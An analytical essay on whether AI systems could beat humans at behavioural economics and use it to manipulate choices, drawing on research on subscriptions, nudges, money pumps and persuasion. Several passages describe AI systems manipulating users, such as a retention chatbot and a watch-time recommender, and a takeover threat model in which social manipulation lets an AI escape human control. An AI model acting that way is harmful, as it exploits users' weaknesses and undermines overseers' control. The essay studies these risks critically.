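# Could AI systems outperform humans at behavioural economics and use it to manipulate human choices?

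## What behavioural economics and manipulation are

Behavioural economics studies how people's economic choices depart, in regular ways, from consistent self-interested choice. The standard economic model describes buyers and savers who know what they want, work out which option gives them most of it and stick to their plans. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which real people differ from this model, including that they care about others, attend to only part of what is in front of them and struggle with self-control. Nobody can plan around random errors, because the next one could go either way, but sellers have built whole products on errors that people make in the same direction each time. The question is whether AI systems could anticipate such errors better than people can, and use that skill against them.

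### A trial subscription

Suppose an online newspaper offers four weeks of access for €1, after which the subscription renews at €21 a month unless the reader cancels. Renewal is the default, meaning what happens if the person choosing does nothing. The page shows a crossed-out €35 next to the €21. Nobody pays €35, but seeing it raises the price the reader considers fair, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The page also presents the €21 price as "70 cents a day". This is an example of framing, because people often draw different conclusions from the same information when it is presented differently. On day 26 an email warns the reader not to lose access to the archive. The wording relies on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it.

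Present bias is the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to abandon plans they made in advance. The reader signs up intending to cancel in week four. In week four, cancelling would take ten dull minutes that day and the saving would come later, so the reader puts it off until the next day, and then does the same again. Economists call present-biased people naive if they do not foresee that they will abandon their plans, and sophisticated if they do.

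In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to estimate how much such inertia raises sellers' revenue. When a bank replaces a card, subscribers usually have to enter the new details, so that month their subscription ends unless they act. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services they studied. From the size of the jumps, they estimated that inertia raised revenue by 87% on average if it comes from inattention, and by 120% if it comes from the effort of cancelling. They think inattention is the more likely cause, but call their evidence circumstantial.

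Those estimates treat the set of people who signed up as fixed. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, relaxed that assumption by offering over a million readers of a European newspaper contracts that either renewed or cancelled automatically. Automatic renewal benefited the firm in the short term, but it cut take-up by 35% and, over 20 months, the total number of subscribers by 23%, because most readers expected their own inertia and allowed for it. A seller who understands a bias and exploits it competently can therefore still end up with fewer customers, because the customers may understand it too.

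Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including the default, the crossed-out price, the wording and the date of the email. A cafeteria has a choice architecture even if nobody planned it, because diners tend to reach for whatever is closest. A nudge changes the choice architecture to shift people's choices without removing options or changing their prices much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge", mostly with benign uses in mind. A dark pattern is an interface designed to get users to choose what serves the designer rather than themselves. One example is the "roach motel" subscription, which is easy to start and hard to cancel.

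Nudges and dark patterns use much the same devices. An employer can automatically enrol staff in a cheap, diversified pension fund or in an expensive, poor one, and inertia will keep people in either. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, calls the helpful versions "light patterns". Sometimes the same design can both help and harm. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) points out that a listener can judge a music service within a few days, but trials usually last 30 or 60 days. A long trial gives people time to learn about the product, but also to forget the renewal date.

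### Persuasion, incentives, coercion and manipulation

Plenty of influence is harmless. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes kinds of influence using the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts would bring more commission. This is rational persuasion, because she gives the staff reasons they can weigh. If the argument fails, she can offer an incentive, overtime pay, which changes their options but leaves them free to refuse. Susser and colleagues count both approaches as persuasion in a narrow sense, because both are open and leave the decision with the team.

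She could also threaten to fire anyone who goes home. This is coercion, because it leaves the staff only one acceptable option. They still know exactly what is happening to them and could explain it afterwards.

Manipulation interferes with how people decide. If the manager threatens dismissals she has no authority to carry out, she deceives her staff about the options they are choosing between. But manipulation does not require lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes.

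Incentives can also become manipulative, because whoever offers a reward can influence people through its timing and wording as well as its size. Susser and colleagues discuss press reports that Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of making $330. Drivers could earn the extra $10, but the $330 target was arbitrary, and the message relied on people's well-documented preoccupation with goals.

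### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions covertly and on purpose, so that they act on someone else's plan while believing the decision is their own. In their account, manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how the target decides, and the practice gets worse as the targeting gets finer, but only hiddenness is strictly necessary. They test this on a martini lover who ought not to drink. His friends don't manipulate him if they tempt him openly by parading martinis in front of him, but they do if they secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, even though he ends up doing what he himself thinks best.

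They add that manipulation, like deceiving and unlike lying, must succeed to count as manipulation. Studies of AI likewise need to distinguish how often a system attempts manipulation (its propensity) from how much the attempts change beliefs or choices (their efficacy).

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, so manipulation is a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, while a road sign about deer is clearly not. Between these, Sunstein considers officials who warn that skipping some precaution will triple the risk of death from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks this warning, though true, can count as mildly manipulative because "triple" frightens people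 more than the numbers warrant. He is more lenient towards a campaign that describes what people lose by wasting energy instead of what they gain by saving it, since they can still work out the overall effect.

Each side makes a fair criticism of the other. Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify what must be disclosed. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that a rough understanding is enough, and that smokers have one. The pictures would be manipulative, they say, if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to move smokers on to drink. They object that Sunstein's word "sufficiently" requires a value judgement about how much deliberation a person is owed. That seems right, and Sunstein accepts that the word leaves some openness. A decade later, in *Defining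 Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) refers to influence that "does not respect" the capacity for reflective choice, and grants that no single definition exists.

Both accounts assume a human manipulator with human intentions. Carroll and colleagues ask what would still apply to an AI system that nobody meant to be manipulative. They settle on four criteria but don't claim that these form a definition.

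The first is incentive, which a system has if influencing people raises the reward it receives in training. On a causal diagram of the system, the incentive appears as a path from its actions, through the person's state of mind or behaviour, to its reward. For example, a video recommender rewarded for watch time could gain by drawing users into a long series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. A system may not have learned to act on an incentive, so Carroll and colleagues add intent. They say a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition distinguishes systematic influence from accidental influence without claiming that the system has an inner life.

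Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm, the last criterion, is whether they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is hard to determine because people's tastes and beliefs change anyway. But dropping the harm criterion is also a problem, because a rule against all intentional influence would prohibit a tutoring program that picks the order of maths exercises to change what students believe.

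A guilt trip can be manipulation under Sunstein's definition but not under the hidden-influence account. One of Sunstein's opening cases is a parent who urges an adult child to visit by recalling the years of child-rearing and adding that he may not live much longer. The hidden-influence account excludes this case because the child sees what her parent is doing. If she gives in, on this account, she has either had no real choice or acted on bad reasons. Under Sunstein's definition, whether the parent manipulates her depends on how far the guilt crowds out her own judgement about whether to visit.

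Suppose the parent is replaced by a newspaper's customer-service chatbot, which is trained to keep subscribers and answers a request to cancel with a plea about struggling reporters. Of the four criteria, it meets incentive, and it meets intent if it chose the plea for its likely effect. Harm depends on whether the subscriber still wants the paper. Covertness is harder to judge, because she can see the plea but may not know that the chatbot selected it as the one most likely to work on her. The number of replies counted as "manipulative" would depend on whose account of manipulation was used.

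Work on AI has mostly treated manipulation as hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition suits experiments, because a researcher can give the AI an objective and know that the user has not seen it, but it excludes manipulation that isn't hidden, such as an open guilt trip. A broader working definition is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation or exploits weaknesses in it, usually covertly.

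### What "outperforming humans" would mean

An AI system could outperform humans at behavioural economics by controlling its own choices better than people control theirs, by predicting human choices better, or by changing them more. None of these abilities guarantees another, though people easily confuse them. For example, a compulsive gambler may be excellent at designing slot machines, and a meteorologist can predict rain without causing it.

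Researchers can test self-control on the AI system alone. They give a model the tasks they would give a volunteer, such as choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later, and check whether its answers stay the same when only the wording changes and whether it keeps to a plan it has made. Sunstein writes that AI need not suffer from present bias, but adds in a footnote that it might. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) likens generative models to fast, intuitive human thinking and describes them as prone to the same kinds of bias, some of which they absorb from human training data.

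The evidence on prediction comes from forecasting contests, in which researchers ask a model and some people to predict what participants will do in an experiment whose results they have not seen, then score both against what happened. Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which suitably prompted language models reproduced people's survey answers and experimental behaviour with high accuracy. They also report doubts about whether simulated people vary as real people do. That matters for steering, because a forecast that is right about the average reader can be useless for one who is about to cancel. Steering her also requires knowing what would stop her, which even a correct forecast that she will cancel does not provide.

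Only experiments on people can show that a system changes choices. Researchers randomly assign participants to deal with the AI, a human persuader or neither, then compare what they do afterwards. The Behavioural Insights Team separates effects on feelings, beliefs and actions, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a shift in belief as its measure. A change in belief may not change what someone does. For example, a person can come to think better of a newspaper and still not buy it. Even a measured change in choices doesn't show whether manipulation or good argument produced it.

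Whether an AI system outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. An average person is relatively easy to beat at prediction and persuasion, since most people have never had to do either for a living. A paid professional, such as a salesperson, fundraiser or marketing specialist, is harder to beat, and a research team is harder still. A team can pool expertise, collect data and run trials, as Miller and colleagues did with their million readers, and it can find out that a scheme loses subscribers before the whole business depends on it. A newspaper reader who wants to cancel her subscription usually faces something closer to a research team than to an average person, so an AI system that persuades better than ordinary volunteers would not necessarily make her position worse.

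The comparison also depends on scale. An AI system that is only as persuasive as a good salesperson in each conversation could still change more choices in total, because it can hold many conversations at once without tiring.

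## The argument from better self-control

One argument for expecting AI systems to steer people starts from self-control. People break their own plans, while a well-built system might keep to its plans, so the system should have the upper hand when the two deal with each other. Written out in full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. The system departs less from consistent choice than people do.
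2. People depart from consistent choice in regular ways, and the system can predict how.
3. The system can change the situations in which people choose, for example through prices, rewards, timing, wording or information.
4. Anyone who can predict people's departures and change the situations in which they choose can lead them to options they would otherwise have refused.
5. The system has objectives that some of these choices would serve, and it acts on them.
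6. Neither competitors nor people's own experience put a stop to this.
7. Therefore people end up choosing what serves the system's objectives.

Consistent choosers rank their options in a single order and don't change it merely because time has passed or someone has reworded the question.

The conclusion seems to follow without the first premise. If a system can predict people, can change the situations they choose in, has a use for their choices and meets no resistance, it can steer them even if its own behaviour is erratic. Better self-control matters only if it makes one of the other premises more likely.

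### Why a system might remove its own irrationalities

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will travel in circles, spending time and energy without improving her position by her own standards.

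Other people can make money from a circle like this, using a method philosophers call a money pump. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays 1 penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent has its apple back but is 3 pence poorer. If it began with 99 pence and its preferences stay the same, it will lose all its money in 33 rounds. The trader doesn't have to lie, and the agent agrees to every swap.

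Omohundro connects such losses to a theorem about expected utility. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Bales gives the example of a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the probabilities with the agent's own degrees of belief. According to Omohundro, any agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return.

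Humans face some pressure to correct such weaknesses, because competitors profit from them. But markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI system to also repair weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. It could inspect its own structure and repair every weakness it found, as long as the repair didn't take too many resources. It would have good reason to do this, because an improvement to its software would benefit it for the rest of its existence.

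In this reasoning, the AI system is the potential victim, and it becomes consistent so that adversaries can't drain its resources. The argument about manipulation reverses the roles. Humans keep their weaknesses because they can't rewrite their own decision-making, and the AI system is the adversary with what Omohundro calls "an incentive to find your irrationalities".

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the ability to influence people as a strategic asset in its own right. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the system could use to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it wants. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technology research and making money. Self-control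 is not on the list, although strategic planning presumably requires some. Bostrom also thinks AI systems might have very different mixes of skills, so a system could be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. For example, a system that was good at AI research might start with poor social skills and build itself better ones.

### A consistent seller and a present-biased buyer

Few people would pay for a series of swaps that left them with the apple they started with. Present bias is a more common weakness. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) examines how a profit-maximising firm would design contracts for customers who are only partly aware of their own present bias. It considers products such as gym memberships, where the effort comes before the benefit, and products such as credit card spending, where the benefit comes before the payment.

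Suppose a gym visit takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of benefit later. The buyer halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. When she considers joining for next month, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so a visit looks worth 5 − 3 = 2, and ten visits look worth 20. She also halves any fee that is due later, so she will accept one of up to 40. This is also what the ten visits are worth without any halving, since 10 × (10 − 6) = 40.

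On the day of each visit, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts for half. Since 5 is less than 6, she stays at home. She does this on all ten days and ends up owing 40 for a gym she never used. If the gym charged her on the day she joined, she would pay no more than 20, because the fee would then count in full.

A sophisticated buyer with the same bias foresees that she would skip every visit, so she pays nothing. But she might pay for a contract that gives her 1 unit at each visit. This lowers the immediate cost of a visit to 5, which equals the halved benefit, so a slightly larger payment would make her go. Counting the payment, each visit now brings her 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, so she would accept a fee of up to 50 due later. The gym would return 10 of this and keep 40. Before running costs, it earns as much from her as from the naive buyer, and she gets her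 exercise. A seller who understands present bias can therefore profit by helping a buyer overcome it, provided the buyer understands it too.

Real gym members may not forecast their attendance well. DellaVigna and Malmendier compared the contracts that members of three US health clubs chose with how often they attended. They offer the comparison as evidence against the usual assumption that customers predict their use correctly and pick the best contract for it.

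The gym's buyer is completely naive, but a buyer who is only slightly naive can lose heavily too. Heidhues and Koszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, show this with a model of borrowing. A borrower receives c, repays q in the next period and r in the period after that. When she signs, she wants to maximise c − k(q) − k(r), where k(x) is the burden of repaying x. When the first repayment falls due, she multiplies the burden of the second by β, which is below 1 if she is present-biased. A naive borrower expects her β to be higher than it will be.

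Suppose the burden equals the sum repaid, and a borrower has a β of 0.5 but believes it is 0.55. A lender offers her 100, to be repaid next month, and lets her put off the repayment by a month if she then pays 190. She expects to pay on time, because 0.55 × 190 = 104.5, which is more than 100. When the bill arrives, the later payment feels like only 0.5 × 190 = 95, so she puts it off and owes 190. Her misjudgement of 0.05 has cost her 90. A better estimate would not make her much safer, because if she believed her β was 0.51, the lender could set the late payment at 198 and the same thing would happen.

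A borrower who knew that her β was 0.5 would predict her own behaviour and refuse the contract. Heidhues and Koszegi conclude that borrowers who are even slightly too optimistic about their self-control have abruptly lower welfare than those who judge it correctly. Borrowers who are too pessimistic lose nothing. The lender doesn't need to know which kind of borrower it has, because their responses to the contract separate them. Someone who rightly believed that her β was 0.55 would take the same loan and repay 100 on time.

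Heidhues and Koszegi compare these contracts with credit cards of the period, many of which charged no interest to customers who cleared their balance within a month but charged interest on every purchase if they carried over even $1. They measure a borrower's welfare by what she wanted when she signed, though one could object that a borrower who delays repayment also gets what she wants at the time. They point out that naive borrowers underestimate the cost of credit and borrow too much, which hurts them in the later periods as well.

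### Why competition may not help

Competition between lenders does not protect naive borrowers in Heidhues and Koszegi's model. If one lender made a profit of 90 from each naive borrower, others would offer larger loans for the same apparent repayment until no lender made a profit. The penalties would then pay for the attractive initial terms, and naive borrowers would still borrow too much and repay later than they had planned.

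A rival could try telling customers about the trap, but this may not be profitable. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, by Gabaix and Laibson, explains why, using products with expensive extras such as printers and ink. Suppose a printer costs 100 to make. Half of all buyers don't think about ink and later pay 40 more for it than it costs to supply. The firm therefore makes an average of 20 per buyer on ink, and competition pushes the price of the printer down to 80. The other half know about the ink, so they buy the cheap printer and get refills elsewhere, though they would pay 5 to avoid the trouble.

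Now a rival sells a printer at 100, with ink at cost, and runs advertisements explaining how the other firms make their money. A customer who understands the advertisement compares 100 for the rival's printer with 85 for the cheap one and the nuisance of refills. She buys the cheap one, so the rival has paid to educate her without making a sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

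The curse depends on the refills, because without a close substitute for the expensive ink, the educated customer would compare 100 with 80 + 40 = 120 and choose the honestly priced printer. Customers who expect a trap can also stay away, as many newspaper readers did when Miller and colleagues offered them automatic renewal. The premise that nothing stops exploitation is therefore true only in some markets.

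Better information about individual customers could make exploitation more common. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Koszegi (2017) find that firms are more willing to exploit customers' mistakes, even when doing so is wasteful, if they can tell from outside information which customers are naive. This holds for both competitive firms and monopolies. An AI system that could identify naive customers from their past behaviour would give firms this information.

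### Steering people who make no mistakes

People with perfectly consistent preferences can also be influenced. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

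With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If the prosecutor ordered a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the 30 of every 100 defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she calculates that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

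No investigation could get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only if at least half of the people in the defendant's position are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants she can convict at most 60 people. In general, if someone interprets evidence correctly, her beliefs after seeing it must average out to what she believed before. Here the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages out to her initial belief of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0). If only 10 defendants in 100 were guilty, the prosecutor could get at most 20 convictions.

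The judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, rightly acquitting 40 defendants and rightly convicting 30. She would have done equally well by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone. The prosecutor has therefore changed her decisions without making them less accurate than they would have been with no investigation. A perfect investigation, however, would have let her decide every case correctly. Since nothing is hidden from her, this would not count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account.

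The limit protects the judge only because she knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation. A judge who took every incriminating report at face value would convict all 100 defendants if the prosecutor arranged for reports against all of them. Weaknesses in people's reasoning therefore let others steer them further, but people without any weaknesses can still be steered to some extent.

Bales makes the related point that an AI agent immune to money pumps might still lose out to a fraudster who feeds it false information, an investor who understands the stock market better or a state that threatens it with force. Likewise, even if everyone overcame present bias, an AI system that knew more than its users and selected what they saw could still influence their choices.

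### Would a capable system be consistent?

Bales mainly challenges the claim that AI systems as capable as humans would behave as if maximising expected utility. He traces it to Omohundro and to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and divides the case for it into parts.

It relies on the idea that every departure from expected utility exposes an agent to a money pump. An agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser if its preferences meet four conditions:

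- Completeness requires that it can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity rules out circles like the one with the apple.
- Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, but will keep B when C is too likely.

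According to Bales, philosophers have devised money pumps for the first three conditions, though one of them, Elliott Thornley, disputes that the pump for completeness works on AI. Nobody has devised one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or even less. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. Bales can also imagine a sensible reason for such preferences. A system built to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and give something up to avoid any chance of it.

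Bales also doubts that capable systems would remove every exploitable weakness. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can make a board's preferences circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. On a three-member board, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely and still vote this way, so either the weakness does them little harm or voting has advantages that make up for it.

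A weakness harms an agent only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can do so. Removing it takes effort that developers could spend on improving the system at something else, such as financial reasoning. Calculating expected utility exactly also becomes impractical when a system distinguishes between very many possible states of the world. A system with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. For example, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could make its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which would leave it worse off by the original system's preferences.

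Bales's last objection is that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. The agent with the apple might want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If so, it got what it wanted each time and lost nothing by its own standards. The claim that AI systems depart less from consistent choice than people do therefore has no content until someone decides which differences between outcomes count. Calling the gym member inconsistent, for example, assumes that a visit shouldn't lose its appeal merely because it is happening today. That seems a fair assumption about her, since she planned to go and agreed to pay for it, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

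The argument about manipulation is compatible with most of this, because it requires only that a system be more consistent than people. Bales allows that development and competition would push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He also raises the possibility, which he credits to Yudkowsky, that a system might be immune only to exploitation that humans are capable of. Such a system could have many inconsistencies and still seem consistent in most of its dealings with people.

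But even if AI systems are pushed towards consistency, we don't know how consistent they will become. Bales mentions some evidence that greater intelligence can make agents less consistent. Humans violate the conditions for expected utility in various ways, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. This might be because an agent that notices more detail forms more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. The evidence isn't conclusive, as Bales acknowledges, but it makes it risky to assume that a more capable system will be more consistent, so researchers have to measure consistency.

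### What self-control adds to influence

Being more consistent than people would not by itself give a system any knowledge of them. A program that always buys the cheapest government bond of a given length has perfectly consistent preferences over bonds, but it contains no information about why people pay for gyms they don't use. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely, but a system without present bias would not learn about present bias that way. It would have to learn from data about humans, and an inconsistent system could learn from the same data.

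Consistency doesn't give a system any means of influence either. In the examples above, the gym writes the contract, the lender sets the penalty and the prosecutor chooses the investigation. If the gym could only sell single visits at a fixed price, it would earn nothing from a member who stays at home, even if it understood present bias. An AI system that sets prices or rewards has more ways to influence people than one that only answers questions, even if the two are equally consistent.

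The gym's owner doesn't need self-control to exploit the lack of it in others. Suppose she has the same bias as the member and halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. She values a fee of 40 due later at 20, which is still better than nothing, so she offers the contract. The people who designed subprime mortgages presumably broke a few of their own savings plans too, but these lapses don't seem to have hindered their work.

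One reply is that influence often takes patience. A salesperson might have to make a tedious follow-up call today, whose unpleasantness he rates at 6, to earn a commission next month that he rates at 10. If he halves the value of the commission because it comes later, it counts for only 5, and he doesn't make the call, for the same reason the gym member doesn't go to the gym. A system without present bias would make the call every time and put in the months of friendly contact that some kinds of persuasion require.

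Better self-control is a real advantage over an individual but a much smaller one over a company, because an organisation can carry out a scheme that requires great patience even if its staff have poor self-control. For example, sales managers set daily targets so that present-biased staff make their calls, and a newspaper's software sends its reminder on day 26 whatever mood the staff are in.

A consistent system would be safe from money pumps, which users could use to take back what a system with circular preferences had gained from them. Defenders might also say that this stops people from exploiting the system in return, but a perfectly consistent seller can still have customers who take advantage of it. The makers of cheap printers don't have circular preferences, and they still lose money on every customer who buys refills elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson describe these customers as exploiting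 the firms' marketing schemes, and they find that firms can't profitably drive them away.

The most convincing reply is that self-control and influence could have the same cause. Developers' efforts to make AI systems more capable might make them more consistent, better at predicting people and more persuasive all at once. Self-control would then be a sign of a system's influence but not the source of it. This is plausible, but a system could also gain some of these abilities without the others. Bales points out that effort spent on consistency is not available for other improvements, and Bostrom expects AI systems to have uneven skills.

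The argument also works only if the system has goals that people's choices would serve, and consistency doesn't guarantee this. Omohundro thinks almost any goal would be enough, because more space, time, energy and matter would help a system achieve nearly anything, and a system without concern for people would take them regardless of who got hurt. His example is a robot that cares only about chess and tries to steal resources to play more of it. Bales replies that such predictions depend on what the goals are like. A robot that values every game of chess it could win, at any time or place, has much more reason to gather resources than one that only wants to win its current game.

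However, AI systems don't need to develop such goals themselves, because companies can supply them. A gym that trains a chatbot to sell memberships gives it a goal, a contract to offer and perhaps past members' attendance records. The chatbot could then sign up people who will never come, even if its self-control were no better than theirs.

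## How far human experts can steer choices

A chatbot would be better than a gym's marketing staff at steering choices only if it signed up more people than they did. Human experts have a long record with which to compare AI systems. Since Thaler and Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008, behavioural scientists have run hundreds of experiments on how changes in choice architecture affect what people do. Most tested nudges meant to benefit the public or their recipients, such as reminders to pay a tax bill.

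### The average nudge

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), an influential meta-analysis, combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies with over two million participants into one estimate. The average effect was d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers can use it to compare a study of calories with a study of savings. Suppose diners at a cafeteria eat 700 calories at lunch on average, with a standard deviation of 200. A nudge with a d of 0.43 would change that average by 86 calories, and one with a d of 0.04 would change it by 8.

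The smaller figure comes from Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, who reanalysed the same data. Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, which makes the published average too high. One sign of it is that small published studies show larger effects than big ones. Small studies produce noisy estimates, some too high and some too low, and this gap appears if researchers don't publish the low ones.

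Mertens and colleagues found this pattern themselves and judged the bias moderate, but Maier and colleagues judged it severe. Maier's team combined several statistical models, giving more weight to those that best predicted the data. Some of the models estimate how much less likely a weak result is to be published, and others use the link between a study's precision and its result. With this method, the estimated average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

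Maier and colleagues calculated that the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a real one, so despite the paper's title, this doesn't prove that nudges do nothing on average. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, their estimate rose to 0.11. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

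Newer work doesn't support the original figure. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite an average of 0.23 for preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect data. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering some 30 million participants, which found an average of 0.27. This fell to almost exactly zero after a correction for the inflated results of small studies, though such corrections can go too far. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached the conclusion in their title after adjusting for publication bias.

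### Defaults and reminders

These averages cover interventions that have little in common except the name. Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?* describes a test of messages asking people to register as organ donors while they applied for a driving licence. The best message increased sign-ups by about 30%, but the extra people made up less than 0.1% of those who saw it (d = 0.05).

Countries can also change the default, so that everyone counts as a donor unless they object. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* reproduces a well-known comparison of European countries. Consent ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands where people had to opt in, and from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria where they had to opt out. This isn't an experiment, because the countries differ in other ways, but it is hard to imagine a message on a web page producing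 such a gap. Collins doubts that we learn anything from averaging the two kinds of nudge, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, has made a similar complaint about meta-analysis in general.

Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into three groups, and Maier and colleagues corrected each group's average separately:

| What the nudge changes | Examples | Average d before correction | Average d after correction (95% interval) |
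|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Simpler wording, comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Arrangement of options | Defaults, the range of options on offer | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Help with carrying out intentions | Reminders, commitments made in advance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

Most of the remaining effect is in the group that includes defaults, but the interval is wide enough that even this average could be close to zero. Reminders do badly. They can only help people who want to do something and would otherwise forget, while a default applies to everyone who does nothing, whatever their reason.

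Defaults can still fail. Szaszi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. In a study of colonoscopies, patients who received a letter with an appointment already booked were less likely to turn up than patients who had to book for themselves, 63% of whom came.

A default may also change what a form records more than it changes what happens later. Thaler found that when someone dies, hospital staff usually ask the family about organ donation, and often set presumed consent aside because it doesn't record an actual choice. A default subscription has no such safeguard, since the seller can charge the card without asking anybody.

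### The full record of two nudge units

Correcting for missing studies always involves some guesswork about what they found. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) could include unpublished trials because it used the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. One works with federal agencies, and the other, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mainly with cities. Excluding trials that didn't fit a common format left 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people.

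The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged, such as getting a vaccine or paying a fine on time, by 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper, the median academic nudge reached 484 people. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and a measured effect must be roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, the result will be significant only if chance makes the measured effect about three times too large. They estimated that academic trials without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. The median nudge in the government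 trials reached about 10,000 people, so chance affected the results much less.

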